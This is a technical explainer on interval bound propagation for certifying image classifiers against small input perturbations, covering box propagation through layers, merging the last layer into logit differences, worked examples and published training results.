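# Interval bound propagation: guaranteed bounds on logit differences and the training loss built from them

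## Robust classification as a question about logit differences

Interval bound propagation (IBP) computes guaranteed limits on a neural network's outputs when its input may lie anywhere in a given range. Most work on it concerns image classifiers, where IBP can sometimes prove that the network's answer will stay the same as long as no pixel changes by more than a small amount. The limits are quick to compute, so researchers also use them in training to make the proof succeed more often. IBP belongs to neural network verification, which aims to prove statements about every input in a set, including untested ones.

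### Classifiers, logits and cross-entropy

A feed-forward classifier passes its input x through a sequence of layers. Each layer takes a vector z and applies an affine map Wz + b, where the matrix W holds the weights and the vector b the biases. Every layer except the last then applies a fixed function, the activation, to each coordinate of the result. The usual activation in this field is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(t) = max(0, t). A ReLU is active when its input is positive and inactive when its input is negative. For K classes, the last layer returns K raw scores f_i(x), the logits, and the network predicts the class with the largest logit.

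Training needs a smoother measure of success than right or wrong. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities, p_i = exp(f_i) / Σ_j exp(f_j), and the cross-entropy loss is −log p_y, where y is the true class. Dividing the numerator and denominator of p_y by exp(f_y) gives

−log p_y = log(1 + Σ over i ≠ y of exp(f_i − f_y)).

Only gaps between logits appear on the right. Adding the same constant to every logit changes neither the prediction nor the loss.

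The following network, with two inputs, two ReLUs and three classes, is small enough to work through by hand:

h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2), h2 = ReLU(x1 − x2)

f0 = 2·h1, f1 = h1 − h2, f2 = h1 + h2 − 0.5

For the input x = (1, 0.5), with true class 0, h1 = 1.5 and h2 = 0.5, so the logits are 3, 1 and 1.5. The network predicts class 0, with a softmax probability of about 0.74 and a loss of about 0.31.

### From infinitely many inputs to K − 1 minimisation problems

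An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has altered slightly so that the network misclassifies it. Standard training gives little protection. In *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) trained a network this way on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, and it misclassified 0.65% of the test images. The error rate rose to 27.72% when an attacker could change each pixel by up to 0.1, on a scale from 0 to 1, and to 99.57% when the limit was 0.2.

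A robustness guarantee for an input x must hold for every input x' in a chosen set, called the perturbation set. The usual choice is the ℓ∞ ball of radius ε around x, which contains every x' whose coordinates each differ from those of x by at most ε. If x is an image, all pixels can change at once and independently of one another. For the small network with ε = 0.5, x1 ranges from 0.5 to 1.5 and x2 from 0 to 1.

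For each wrong class i, let

d_i(x') = f_y(x') − f_i(x')

be the logit difference: the true class's logit minus that of class i. Large values are safe. The network predicts y at x' when d_i(x') is positive for every i ≠ y, if a tie counts as a failure. Now let d*_i be the exact minimum, the smallest value that d_i takes anywhere in the perturbation set. The network is robust at x, meaning that it predicts y at every x' in the set, exactly when d*_i > 0 for every i ≠ y.

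If every d*_i is positive, the network is robust, because d_i(x') is never smaller than d*_i for any x' in the ball. Conversely, suppose some d*_i is zero or negative. The logits are continuous and the ball is closed and bounded, so some x' in the ball attains this minimum. At that x', the logit of class i is at least as large as that of the true class, so the network is not robust.

Sources differ slightly in how they write this condition. *On Using Certified Training towards Empirical Robustness* (De Palma, Durand and colleagues, 2024) also allows a minimum of exactly zero, which matters only for ties. Gowal and colleagues reverse the difference to f_i − f_y and bound it from above.

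A claim about infinitely many inputs thus becomes K − 1 minimisation problems, nine for a digit and 999 for a classifier with a thousand classes. In the small network the two differences are

d_1 = h1 + h2 and d_2 = h1 − h2 + 0.5,

with values 2 and 1.5 at x itself. Whether the network is robust there depends on how far each can fall within the box.

### Why the exact minimum is hard to compute

Without activations, d_i would be linear and trivial to minimize, because a linear function on a box has its minimum at a corner, and the signs of its coefficients determine which one. ReLUs make d_i a piecewise linear function that need not be convex. In the small network, the term −h2 makes d_2 non-convex. If x2 stays at 1 while x1 grows from 0.5 to 1.5, d_2 rises from 2 to 2.5 at x1 = 1 and then stays flat, which a convex function cannot do. For non-convex functions in general, a search that always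 moves downhill can stop at a point that is lowest only among its neighbours.

Minimising d_i over any one linear piece is a linear program, which can be solved in polynomial time. Fixing which ReLUs are active makes d_i linear, and linear inequalities describe the inputs that produce this pattern. In the small network, x1 + x2 is at least 0.5 on the whole box, so the first ReLU is always active. The second is unstable because its input x1 − x2 ranges from −0.5 to 1.5 and takes both signs, which leaves two cases to solve.

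- If x1 ≥ x2, then d_1 = 2·x1 and d_2 = 2·x2 + 0.5. The minima are 1 and 0.5.
- If x1 ≤ x2, then d_1 = x1 + x2 and d_2 = x1 + x2 + 0.5. Both coordinates are now at least 0.5, so the minima are 1 and 1.5.

Hence d*_1 = 1 and d*_2 = 0.5, and the network is robust at x for ε = 0.5.

With n unstable ReLUs there can be 2^n cases, and probably no method avoids this growth on every network. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) proved in *Reluplex* that it is NP-complete to decide whether some input that satisfies given linear constraints leads to an output that satisfies others. For robustness, the question is whether some x' in the ball has d_i(x') ≤ 0. NP-completeness means that a polynomial-time algorithm for this problem would yield one for every problem in NP, and most computer scientists doubt that such an algorithm exists.

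The problem is hard because ReLUs can imitate logic gates. If q1, q2 and q3 are each 0 or 1, the expression 1 − ReLU(1 − q1 − q2 − q3) equals 1 when any of them is 1, and 0 otherwise. A network that adds up many such gates can encode 3-SAT, a standard hard problem. In 3-SAT, each clause is an "or" of three terms, and the task is to choose truth values that make every clause true. The sum reaches the number of clauses only if every clause is true. The inputs may lie anywhere between 0 and 1, so additional ReLUs keep them close to 0 or 1.

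Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, found flaws in this proof and repaired them. The original argument that the problem lies in NP did not bound the size of the numbers in the input that serves as evidence, and the treatment of nearly-0 and nearly-1 values had a gap. The repaired proof of membership in NP instead uses as evidence a list of which linear piece each activation is on, and the problem that remains can be solved by linear programming. It follows that the whole problem is solvable in polynomial time if the number of ReLUs stays below a fixed bound. Sälzer and Lange also proved that, without such a bound, the problem is NP-hard even for networks with a single hidden layer and a single output.

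These statements are about the worst case, and particular networks can be much easier to verify. Katz and colleagues proved several properties of networks from a prototype aircraft collision avoidance system, each with 300 ReLUs. Checking all 2^300 cases is infeasible, but their algorithm splits a ReLU into its two cases only when necessary, and many ReLUs never needed splitting.

### Attacks and verifiers

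When the exact minimum is out of reach, one can approximate it from above or from below. An attack searches the perturbation set for a bad input. Whatever input x_adv it returns, d_i(x_adv) is a value that d_i really takes, so the minimum can be no larger. A verifier, in the usage of De Palma and colleagues, is any method that computes a number L_i no larger than the minimum. Together they bracket it:

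L_i ≤ d*_i ≤ d_i(x_adv).

If d_i(x_adv) is zero or negative for some i, the network is not robust and x_adv is a counterexample. If the lower bound L_i is positive for every i ≠ y, the network is robust. If neither condition holds, we don't know whether the network is robust. Only the lower bound can prove robustness, and only if it is sound, meaning no input in the perturbation set violates it.

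The standard attack is projected gradient descent (PGD). It starts at a random point of the ball and computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. It then moves every coordinate a fixed distance in the direction that raises the loss, and moves any coordinate that has left the ball back to the boundary. It repeats this many times, often from several starting points. On the small network, a single gradient step aimed at class 2 finds the exact minimum of d_2. Near x the difference d_2 equals 2·x2 + 0.5, so the step lowers x2 to 0 and reaches d_2 = 0.5. The attack alone does not show that no lower value exists; proving that required the two cases above.

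PGD can miss misclassified inputs in larger networks. Gowal and colleagues give an example using an MNIST image of an eight and a medium-sized convolutional network that they trained with IBP for ε = 0.1. They ran 200 PGD steps from each of 10 random starting points, and the network still classified the worst image found as an eight. They then ran an exhaustive search with a mixed-integer programming solver and found an image within the same ε that the network classified as a two.

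They trace the miss to two causes. First, the bad inputs lay only in a corner of the ball, and steps of a fixed size can bounce between the ball's edges without landing there. Second, the gradient pointed away from that corner over much of the ball. A smaller step size might help with the first problem but would not help with the second.

One missed digit shows that attacks can fail, but not how often. The uncertainty over a whole test set can be very large. In the same experiments, an MNIST network trained on PGD examples had an error rate of 1.34% under attack at ε = 0.1. The true worst-case error rate may well be close to that, but the solver could not prove any upper bound below the trivial 100% within its time limit.

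Verifiers are either complete or incomplete. Given enough time, a complete verifier settles whether the network is robust at x. It usually works by branch and bound. It computes a lower bound on d_i and, if this is not positive, splits the problem, for instance into the case where one unstable ReLU is active and the case where it is inactive. It then bounds each case separately and splits again any case whose bound is not positive. Once every ReLU in a case has a fixed state, a linear program gives the exact minimum of d_i for that case. The two-case analysis of the small network is a search of this kind with a single split. An incomplete verifier stops at its first bound. If that bound is zero or negative, the network may still be robust, because the bound may be loose, meaning far below the exact minimum.

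How long a complete solver takes depends on the network and on ε. Gowal and colleagues allowed ten minutes per image for a small MNIST network trained with a rival method for provable robustness, and the solver ran out of time on 3 of 10,000 test images at ε = 0.1 and on 58 at ε = 0.3. For a network with 1.8 million hidden units, trained on reduced ImageNet photographs, a complete solver was too slow to use. Solvers have improved a good deal since then, but *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos, 2026) reports that hard instances often still can't be solved within a reasonable computing budget.

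### Where interval bound propagation fits

IBP is an incomplete verifier, and among those that need the least computation. Exact solvers, which treat the two states of each ReLU as separate cases, need the most. Linear relaxations are faster but less accurate, because they replace each unstable ReLU with linear inequalities that its input and output must satisfy. IBP keeps even less information, computing only a lower and an upper limit for every unit, layer by layer. The arithmetic is much older than its use on neural networks. De Palma and colleagues trace it to the interval arithmetic of Sunaga (1958) and Moore (1966), which calculates with ranges instead of single numbers and is useful for tracking rounding and measurement errors. IBP is also related to abstract interpretation, a program analysis technique that runs a program on descriptions of sets of values. Gehr and colleagues applied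 abstract interpretation to the certification of neural networks in 2018, and Mirman and colleagues used a differentiable version to train them the same year. Also in 2018, Gowal and colleagues found that the interval version, with a suitable loss and training schedule, could outperform methods with tighter bounds.

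## Propagating a box through the layers

A box is a set of vectors in which each coordinate can take any value in its own interval, independently of the others. IBP starts with a box that contains the whole perturbation set. At each layer, it computes a new box that contains every output the layer can produce from the previous box. Up to the last hidden layer, IBP uses one rule for affine layers and another for activations. The final layer needs separate treatment because robustness depends on differences between logits.

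### The input box

The ℓ∞ ball is already a box, with lower bounds x − ε and upper bounds x + ε, so IBP can start from it without adding any points.

Pixel values also have a valid range, usually from 0 to 1. In *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation*, Mao, Müller and colleagues (2023) therefore keep only the part of the ball within that range. This part is also a box, found by raising every lower end below 0 to 0 and reducing every upper end above 1 to 1. The notebook *certification interval domain.ipynb* does this in two lines of code for images of 28 by 28 pixels.

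Restricting the input box to valid pixel values makes a real difference on MNIST, where most pixels are black. A black pixel has the value 0, so for ε = 0.1 its interval is [0, 0.1] instead of [−0.1, 0.1]. Without the restriction, the guarantee still holds because the full box contains the smaller one, but the bounds are looser.

Many networks take rescaled pixels as input, so the box must be rescaled in the same way. For CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs, Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, subtract the dataset's mean and divide by its standard deviation. If the standard deviation is 0.25, a limit of ε = 8/255 on the original pixels becomes about 0.125 on the rescaled ones.

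### Affine layers

Take a single neuron, and consider its pre-activation, the value that enters the activation function:

w_1·z_1 + … + w_m·z_m + b, where each z_j lies in [l_j, u_j].

The coordinates of a box vary independently, so one can minimise each term on its own. If w_j is positive, the term w_j·z_j is smallest at the lower end l_j. If w_j is negative, it is smallest at the upper end u_j. The minimum of the whole sum is therefore

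Σ over w_j > 0 of w_j·l_j + Σ over w_j < 0 of w_j·u_j + b.

Swapping l_j and u_j gives the maximum. A neuron with 784 input pixels has an input box with 2^784 corners, but each formula uses only one of them.

For a whole layer, let W⁺ be the matrix W with its negative entries replaced by 0, and W⁻ the matrix W with its positive entries replaced by 0. If l and u are the vectors of lower and upper ends, the new ends are

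lower: W⁺l + W⁻u + b

upper: W⁺u + W⁻l + b.

De Palma (2026), in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, writes the rule in this form. Gowal and colleagues describe the box by its centre μ = (l + u)/2 and its radius r = (u − l)/2 instead. The rule then becomes

new centre: Wμ + b

new radius: |W|r,

where |W| contains the absolute values of the weights. The radius is half the length of each interval, although Kaulen and colleagues call it the edge length.

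The two forms give the same box. Putting l = μ − r and u = μ + r into the formula for the lower ends gives

W⁺(μ − r) + W⁻(μ + r) + b = (W⁺ + W⁻)μ + b − (W⁺ − W⁻)r = Wμ + b − |W|r.

The last step uses W⁺ + W⁻ = W and W⁺ − W⁻ = |W|. The upper ends follow the same way, with a plus sign before |W|r. *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (2019) has the same derivation for a single neuron.

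In the centre form, μ passes through the layer like an ordinary input. The radius r is multiplied by |W|, the matrix of absolute weights, and no bias is added, since a bias shifts both ends of the interval equally and leaves its length unchanged. This form also takes less computation, because it needs only two matrix products, Wμ and |W|r, while working with the ends takes four, W⁺l, W⁻u, W⁺u and W⁻l. Converting between the forms adds a few operations per coordinate, which is usually little compared with a matrix product. *Provably Safe Model Updates* (2025) uses centres and radii for a harder problem, in which the weights are intervals too, and credits the multiplication method to Rump.

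If the input box is the full ball, every input radius is ε and the first layer's interval endpoints are Wx + b ± ε|W|1, where 1 is a vector of ones. Each pre-activation's radius is ε times the sum of its neuron's absolute weights. Suppose a neuron has 784 input pixels and its weights have an average absolute value of 0.05. For ε = 0.1, each pixel can shift the pre-activation by 0.005 on average, but all of them together can shift it by 3.92. An attacker can achieve this full shift by moving every pixel by ε in the direction set by its weight's sign.

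### Activations

An activation function σ that never decreases has its smallest value on an interval at the lower end and its largest at the upper end, so [l, u] becomes [σ(l), σ(u)]. This rule works for ReLU, sigmoid and tanh. A function such as GELU, which falls slightly before it rises, also needs a check for a minimum inside the interval.

For an activation σ, an interval's endpoints are more convenient than its centre and radius, because applying σ to the centre does not in general give the centre of the new interval. IBP therefore uses centres and radii for affine layers and endpoints for activations.

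For a ReLU there are three cases:

- If l ≥ 0, the interval stays as it is.
- If u ≤ 0, it shrinks to the single point 0.
- If l < 0 < u, the ReLU is unstable and the interval becomes [0, u].

A ReLU never lengthens an interval, but an affine layer can lengthen or shorten one. If the absolute values of a neuron's weights sum to less than 1, its pre-activation interval is shorter than its longest input interval. The box therefore does not have to grow at every layer, although it commonly does in practice and Melis and colleagues describe it that way.

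### Convolutions, normalisation and pooling

The affine rule also applies to most other kinds of layer in image classifiers. *Interval Bound Interpolation for Few-shot Learning with Few Tasks* (2022) lists convolutions, fully connected layers and batch normalisation as affine.

In a convolution, each output is a weighted sum over a small patch of the input, with the same weights at every position. To propagate a box, one runs the convolution on the centres as usual, then on the radii with the absolute values of the weights and no bias. Average pooling, which replaces a group of values with their mean, has only positive weights, so the new lower end is the mean of the lower ends, and likewise for the upper ends.

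Batch normalisation subtracts a mean m from a value, divides by a standard deviation s, multiplies by a learned factor γ and adds a learned constant β. If m and s are fixed, as they normally are after training, this is an affine map with weight γ/s, so it multiplies the radius by |γ|/s. *Fast Certified Robust Training with Short Warmup* (2021) points out, ignoring γ, that the layer therefore widens the intervals when s is below 1.

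During training, m and s usually come from the current batch of examples. They therefore depend on the values that the layer normalises, so the layer is no longer affine. *CTBENCH* (2024), a software library and benchmark for training provably robust networks, avoids the problem by computing the bounds with m and s from the unperturbed inputs, which it calls the best practice so far. *SHIELD* (2025) computes m and s from the lower and upper ends pooled together. The resulting intervals describe a layer that normalises with the pooled statistics, which can differ from those of the unperturbed batch.

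Max pooling keeps the largest value in a group. It is not affine, but its output never falls when an input rises, so the reasoning for activations also applies here. The new lower end is the largest of the group's lower ends, and the new upper end is the largest of its upper ends.

*SHIELD* favors average pooling over max pooling for interval analysis because it often produces tighter bounds, but max pooling is tighter for some inputs. For the intervals [0, 1] and [0, 0.2], average pooling gives [0, 0.6] and max pooling gives [0, 1]. For [0, 1] and [0.5, 0.7], average pooling gives [0.25, 0.85], while max pooling gives the shorter interval [0.5, 1].

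Some networks branch, for instance by adding the output of an early layer to that of a later one. The lower bound of the sum is the sum of the two lower bounds, and the upper bound is the sum of the two upper bounds. Programmers rarely have to implement these rules by hand. With auto_LiRPA, a library for computing bounds, the user writes an ordinary forward pass and the library derives bounds for every intermediate value.

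### The smallest box for each layer

Each single-layer rule returns the smallest box that contains every output the layer can produce from its input box. To prove this, it is enough to show that the layer can produce both ends of each interval, since any shorter interval would then miss a possible value.

For an affine layer, the lower end of a neuron's output interval is its value at the corner of the incoming box that the signs of its weights select. For an activation σ, l and u are both permitted inputs, so σ(l) and σ(u) are attainable outputs. For max pooling, the coordinates of a box are independent, so all inputs can be at their lower ends at once, or all at their upper ends.

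Gowal and colleagues start from this property, defining the new ends as the minimum and maximum of each output coordinate over the previous box. The formulas above solve these small optimisation problems. Mao and colleagues likewise define IBP as applying the best possible box to one layer after another.

The bounds on each neuron are also exact for an affine layer and its activation taken together. Because σ is non-decreasing, applying it to the exact ends of the pre-activation interval gives the exact ends of the output interval. So if the input box is exact, every interval in the first hidden layer is the true range of its neuron over the perturbation set.

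From the second hidden layer on, the bounds may be looser than necessary. Two neurons in the same layer may reach their lower bounds at different inputs, but the box still includes the point where both are at their lower bounds, even if no input produces it. The next layer's rule computes the tightest box for the whole set, including any unreachable points.

### The complete pass

The algorithm below propagates a box through a network with N affine layers, stopping at the last hidden layer. The last affine layer produces the logits. The minimum and maximum in the first two lines, and the activation σ, apply to each coordinate separately.

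```
input: x, ε, valid range [low, high] if there is one

l = max(x − ε, low)
u = min(x + ε, high)

for k = 1 to N − 1:
    μ = (l + u) / 2
    r = (u − l) / 2
    μ = W_k μ + b_k
    r = |W_k| r
    l = σ(μ − r)
    u = σ(μ + r)

return l, u
```

The small network with h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2) and h2 = ReLU(x1 − x2) has one hidden layer, so the loop runs once. The input x = (1, 0.5) with ε = 0.5 gives the box [0.5, 1.5] × [0, 1], with centre (1, 0.5) and radius (0.5, 0.5). The inputs aren't restricted to a valid range, so the box needs no clipping. The weights are 1 and 1 for the first neuron and 1 and −1 for the second, and both biases are 0.

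The new centre is (1 + 0.5, 1 − 0.5) = (1.5, 0.5). For the radius all weights count as positive, so both neurons get 0.5 + 0.5 = 1. The pre-activations therefore lie in

x1 + x2: [0.5, 2.5]

x1 − x2: [−0.5, 1.5].

The rule for the ends gives the same numbers. For example, x1 − x2 is smallest when x1 is at its lower end and x2 is at its upper end, so its minimum is 0.5 − 1 = −0.5.

The first ReLU is active on the whole box, so it leaves its interval unchanged. The second is the unstable one, and it raises the lower end to 0. The box for the hidden layer is

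h1 in [0.5, 2.5] and h2 in [0, 1.5].

Both intervals are exact because this is the first hidden layer. The centre of the box is now (1.5, 0.75), but the network's hidden values at x are 1.5 and 0.5. The centre moved because the unstable ReLU cut off the negative part of its interval. In deeper networks, too, the centre of a hidden box generally differs from the layer's output for the unperturbed input, so a program that needs both must compute them separately.

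### Computational cost

An ordinary forward pass does one matrix multiplication per layer and IBP does two, so computing the bounds takes about as much computation as two forward passes. This amount does not depend on ε or on the number of unstable ReLUs. The hidden boxes are the same for every wrong class, so a single pass up to the last hidden layer serves all K − 1 logit differences.

The bounds are also easy to use in training. They consist of sums, products, absolute values and activations, so they are differentiable with respect to the weights almost everywhere, and standard software can compute their gradients automatically. With ReLUs, the exceptions occur where a weight or an endpoint of a pre-activation interval is exactly 0.

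For one neuron with a fixed input box, the derivative of the pre-activation's lower end with respect to w_j is l_j if w_j is positive and u_j if it is negative. In the small network, the lower end of x1 − x2 has derivative 0.5 with respect to the weight on x1 and 1 with respect to the weight on x2, which are the coordinates of the corner where x1 − x2 is smallest. IBP obtains the bound and its gradient without the step-by-step search for a bad input that PGD requires.

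Gowal and colleagues measured how much this saved in 2018. They trained a small MNIST network, with two convolutional layers and a fully connected layer of 100 units before the logits, on a Titan Xp graphics card. One epoch, meaning one pass through the training set, took the following times:

| Training method | Time per epoch |
|---|---|
| Standard training | 1.5 seconds |
| IBP | 3.5 seconds |
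| Training on PGD examples, seven steps per attack | 8.5 seconds |
| Method of Wong and colleagues | 2 minutes |

Wong and colleagues' method also trains on guaranteed bounds but derives them from a linear relaxation. It takes two minutes even with a shortcut that estimates some quantities from 50 random projections. IBP was about 34 times faster, and Gowal and colleagues could not scale the slower method to the largest of their three networks. IBP's speed also gave them time to try many more training settings.

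The absolute times are now dated, but their ratios roughly match the estimates of training time that Melis and colleagues still use. If standard training takes time T per batch, they estimate 2T for IBP and (M + 1)T for PGD training with M attack steps, which is 8T for seven steps. The ratios measured in 2018 are 2.3 for IBP and 5.7 for PGD. The PGD ratio is probably below 8 because some work, such as loading the data, does not grow with the number of passes.

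IBP takes little compute, so it is useful even when stronger verifiers are available. To certify a trained network, Melis and colleagues first discard the test images that it misclassifies and those for which an attack succeeds. They try IBP on the rest and use slower methods only for images that IBP cannot certify, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. Other verifiers can also use the intervals that IBP computes for the hidden layers. CROWN-IBP, which Kaulen and colleagues include in their comparison of training methods, does this and bounds the final output with a linear relaxation.

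## From the last hidden layer to bounds on logit differences

The pass through the hidden layers gives an interval [l_j, u_j] for each unit h_j of the last hidden layer. The remaining steps are the last affine layer and the subtraction that gives the differences d_i. We can bound these steps one after the other, or combine them into a single affine map and bound that. Both approaches give valid lower bounds, but the combined bound is never worse. In the small network, IBP proves nothing unless the two steps are combined.

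### Separate bounds for each logit

The direct approach applies the affine rule once more, which gives an interval for every logit. The difference f_y − f_i cannot be smaller than the lowest possible f_y minus the highest possible f_i, so

d_i ≥ (lower end of f_y) − (upper end of f_i).

Gowal and colleagues start from this bound, with the opposite sign, and *Auditing AI models for Verified Deployment under Semantic Specifications* (2021) uses it to introduce IBP.

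In the small network, the hidden box is h1 in [0.5, 2.5] and h2 in [0, 1.5]. The logits therefore lie in

f0 = 2·h1: [1, 5]

f1 = h1 − h2: [−1, 2.5]

f2 = h1 + h2 − 0.5: [0, 3.5].

The bounds are 1 − 2.5 = −1.5 for d_1 and 1 − 3.5 = −2.5 for d_2. Both are negative, so they do not prove robustness at x, although the network is robust there.

The bounds are so low because they use two values of h1 at once, which no input can produce. The logit f0 is lowest when h1 = 0.5, while f1 and f2 are highest when h1 = 2.5. Subtracting the true class's logit from itself causes the same error. The result should be 0, but the rule gives a lower bound of 1 − 5 = −4.

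More accurate intervals for the logits would not be enough to prove the small network robust. Over the actual perturbation set, the minimum of f0 is 1, the maximum of f1 is 2 and the maximum of f2 is 2.5. Even these exact limits give lower bounds of only 1 − 2 = −1 for d_1 and 1 − 2.5 = −1.5 for d_2. This example shows that the smallest box around all reachable logits may not determine whether a network is robust, whereas Mao and colleagues prove that the smallest box around all reachable logit differences always does.

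### The merged last layer

Let w_i be the row of the last weight matrix W that belongs to class i, and b_i its bias. Then f_i = w_i·h + b_i, where h is the vector of hidden values, and

d_i = (w_y − w_i)·h + (b_y − b_i).

The logit difference is thus an affine function of the hidden values, like a neuron's value before activation, so the affine rule bounds it without first bounding each logit. Gowal and colleagues call this the elision of the last layer.

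All K differences together form one affine layer. Its weight matrix W̃ has the rows w_y − w_i, and its bias vector b̃ has the entries b_y − b_i. If l and u are the vectors of lower and upper ends of the last hidden box, the IBP lower bounds are

d^IBP = W̃⁺l + W̃⁻u + b̃,

with W̃⁺ and W̃⁻ defined as for any other affine layer. This is the formula that De Palma gives. Row y of W̃ is w_y − w_y = 0, and so is entry y of b̃, so entry y of d^IBP is 0. IBP certifies the network at x if every other entry is positive.

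The vectors l and u must be the interval ends after the activation. Suppose a ReLU's pre-activation lies in [−3, −1]. Its output is always 0, so it contributes nothing to d_i. If the merged weight is −1, using the pre-activation upper end would add (−1)(−1) = 1 to the lower bound. The bound could exceed the exact minimum, so it would not be sound.

With the centre μ and radius r of the last hidden box, the formula becomes

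d^IBP = W̃μ + b̃ − |W̃|r.

The following lines complete the algorithm that computes l and u for the last hidden layer:

```
W̃ = (row y of W_N) − (each row of W_N)
b̃ = (entry y of b_N) − (each entry of b_N)

μ = (l + u) / 2
r = (u − l) / 2

return W̃ μ + b̃ − |W̃| r
```

For the small network with true class 0, the rows of W̃ are (0, 0), (1, 1) and (1, −1), and b̃ is (0, 0, 0.5). These are the coefficients of d_1 = h1 + h2 and d_2 = h1 − h2 + 0.5. The lowest value of d_1 on the hidden box is 0.5 + 0 = 0.5, and the lowest value of d_2 is 0.5 − 1.5 + 0.5 = −0.5. Hence

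d^IBP = (0, 0.5, −0.5).

The bound for class 1 is now positive, so no input in the perturbation set can raise the logit of class 1 to that of class 0. The bound for class 2 is still negative, although the exact minimum is 0.5. IBP therefore does not certify the network at x, but a slower verifier now only has to check class 2.

The two bounds come from different corners of the hidden box, (0.5, 0) for d_1 and (0.5, 1.5) for d_2. This is fine because robustness requires each difference to stay positive on its own. Within each difference, every hidden unit now has only one value.

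### Why merging is never worse

Using the separate bounds amounts to minimising d_i over the whole box of logits. The merged bound minimises d_i only over the logit vectors that the last layer can produce from the hidden box. These vectors all lie inside the logit box, so the minimum of d_i over them cannot be lower than its minimum over the whole box. Gowal and colleagues give this justification for the step, and finding the exact gain takes only a little more work.

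In terms of the centre and radius, the lower end of f_y is w_y·μ + b_y − Σ_j r_j|w_yj|, and the upper end of f_i is w_i·μ + b_i + Σ_j r_j|w_ij|. The two approaches therefore give

separate: (w_y − w_i)·μ + b_y − b_i − Σ_j r_j(|w_yj| + |w_ij|)

merged: (w_y − w_i)·μ + b_y − b_i − Σ_j r_j|w_yj − w_ij|.

Only the last terms differ. Subtracting the first line from the second gives the gain for class i:

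Σ_j r_j(|w_yj| + |w_ij| − |w_yj − w_ij|).

By the triangle inequality, |w_yj − w_ij| is at most |w_yj| + |w_ij|. The radii are never negative, so every term of the sum is at least 0, and merging cannot lower the bound.

If the weights w_yj and w_ij have opposite signs, or if either is 0, then |w_yj − w_ij| equals |w_yj| + |w_ij| and hidden unit j contributes nothing to the gain. If they have the same sign, the bracket equals twice the smaller absolute weight, so the unit contributes that smaller weight times the length of its interval, 2r_j.

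A hidden unit whose weights to the two logits have the same sign moves both logits in the same direction, so part of its effect cancels in their difference. Bounding each logit separately ignores this cancellation and counts the shared part twice, once as a fall in f_y and once as a rise in f_i.

In the small network, h1 has weight 2 in f0 and weight 1 in each of the other logits. Its interval has length 2, so it contributes 2 · 1 = 2 to the gain for either class. h2 has weight 0 in f0, so it contributes nothing. Merging therefore raises both bounds by 2, from −1.5 to 0.5 and from −2.5 to −0.5.

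Mao and colleagues prove a more general result about affine layers with no activation between them. Suppose a layer with weights W1 is followed by one with weights W2. Multiplying the matrices first gives the output radius |W2·W1|r, while bounding the layers one at a time gives |W2|·|W1|r. Each entry of W2·W1 is a sum of products, one for each path from one input to one output. Products of opposite sign can cancel only if the absolute values are taken after multiplying. The two radii are therefore equal for every input box exactly when no sum contains both positive and negative products.

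Two paths lead from h_j to d_i through the last layer and the subtraction. The path through f_y has the product w_yj, and the path through f_i has the product −w_ij. Merging helps when these products have opposite signs, which happens when w_yj and w_ij have the same sign.

Merging a convolution with the batch normalisation that follows it leaves the bounds unchanged, because batch normalisation multiplies each value by a single number and does not combine different values. Two affine layers with a ReLU between them cannot be merged by multiplying their matrices, because the ReLU is not affine.

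### The same classifier with different separate bounds

Shifting all logits equally leaves the classifier unchanged, even if the size of the shift depends on the input. If one subtracts h1 from every logit of the small network, the last layer becomes

f0 = h1, f1 = −h2, f2 = h2 − 0.5.

The differences are still h1 + h2 and h1 − h2 + 0.5, so the merged bounds stay at 0.5 and −0.5. The separate bounds change to the same values, because the lower end of f0 is now 0.5 and the upper ends of f1 and f2 are 0 and 1. So two networks with identical softmax probabilities can have very different separate bounds, because these bounds depend on a part of the last layer that has no effect on the classification.

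With three classes, such a shift can always make the two approaches agree. For each hidden unit, subtracting the median of its three last-layer weights from all three leaves at most one positive and one negative weight, so no two classes have nonzero weights of the same sign. With ten classes this is generally impossible, because subtracting any number from ten different weights leaves at least two with the same sign. Merging makes such shifts unnecessary, because any part common to all the weights cancels in w_y − w_i.

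### Cost and use in later methods

Merging adds little computation. The program can pass the centre through the ordinary last layer and then subtract the logits. For the radius, it computes |w_y − w_i|·r instead of |w_i|·r, which takes about as many multiplications for a single image. But unlike |W|, the matrix |W̃| depends on the true class, so a batch with several labels needs several versions of it. With ten classes there are at most ten versions, each with ten rows. With a thousand classes, the extra memory can matter.

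Merging does not change the network, which still returns ordinary logits when it classifies an image. Merging can therefore also improve the bounds for a network trained without it.

Gowal and colleagues list the merged layer among their changes to Mirman and colleagues' earlier training method, and later work often assumes it from the start. De Palma and colleagues combine the subtraction with the last layer before they state the IBP bounds. *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations* (2023) does the same and treats the vector of differences as the output of an ordinary network with the same number of layers. Any method that bounds a network's outputs can then bound the differences. CROWN-IBP, described in *Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks* (2019), uses the merged layer for both its IBP bound and its linear relaxation bound.

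### The effect on training

Merging also changes what a network learns when the training loss includes the bounds. The separate bound for class i contains the penalty r_j(|w_yj| + |w_ij|) for each hidden unit. Training can reduce this penalty by shrinking both weights, including any part they share, even though that part does not affect the classification. The merged bound penalises only the difference between the weights, through the term r_j|w_yj − w_ij|.

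Gowal and colleagues measured the effect on MNIST with ε = 0.4, a large radius chosen to test the limits of IBP. They trained networks of three sizes, ten times each, with and without the merged layer. The loss in this comparison applies the softplus function, log(1 + exp(t)), to the bound for each wrong class separately, with t = −d^IBP_i when the last layer is merged. In all runs, ε rose gradually from 0 during training.

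The table gives the IBP-verified error, which is the share of test images that the network misclassifies or that IBP cannot certify. Each cell contains the median of the ten runs, followed by the 25th and 75th percentiles.

| Network | Trained with separate logit bounds | Trained with the merged last layer |
|---|---|---|
| Small | 30.09% (28.63–32.03%) | 26.21% (24.99–28.49%) |
| Medium | 20.24% (19.77–20.66%) | 19.96% (19.92–20.19%) |
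| Large | 18.32% (17.88–18.55%) | 18.03% (17.93–18.58%) |

Gowal and colleagues used the merged layer to compute every error in the table, including those of the networks trained without it, so the differences come from training alone. If they had also used separate bounds at test time, the errors in the middle column would be at least as high, so the table leaves out any benefit of merging at test time.

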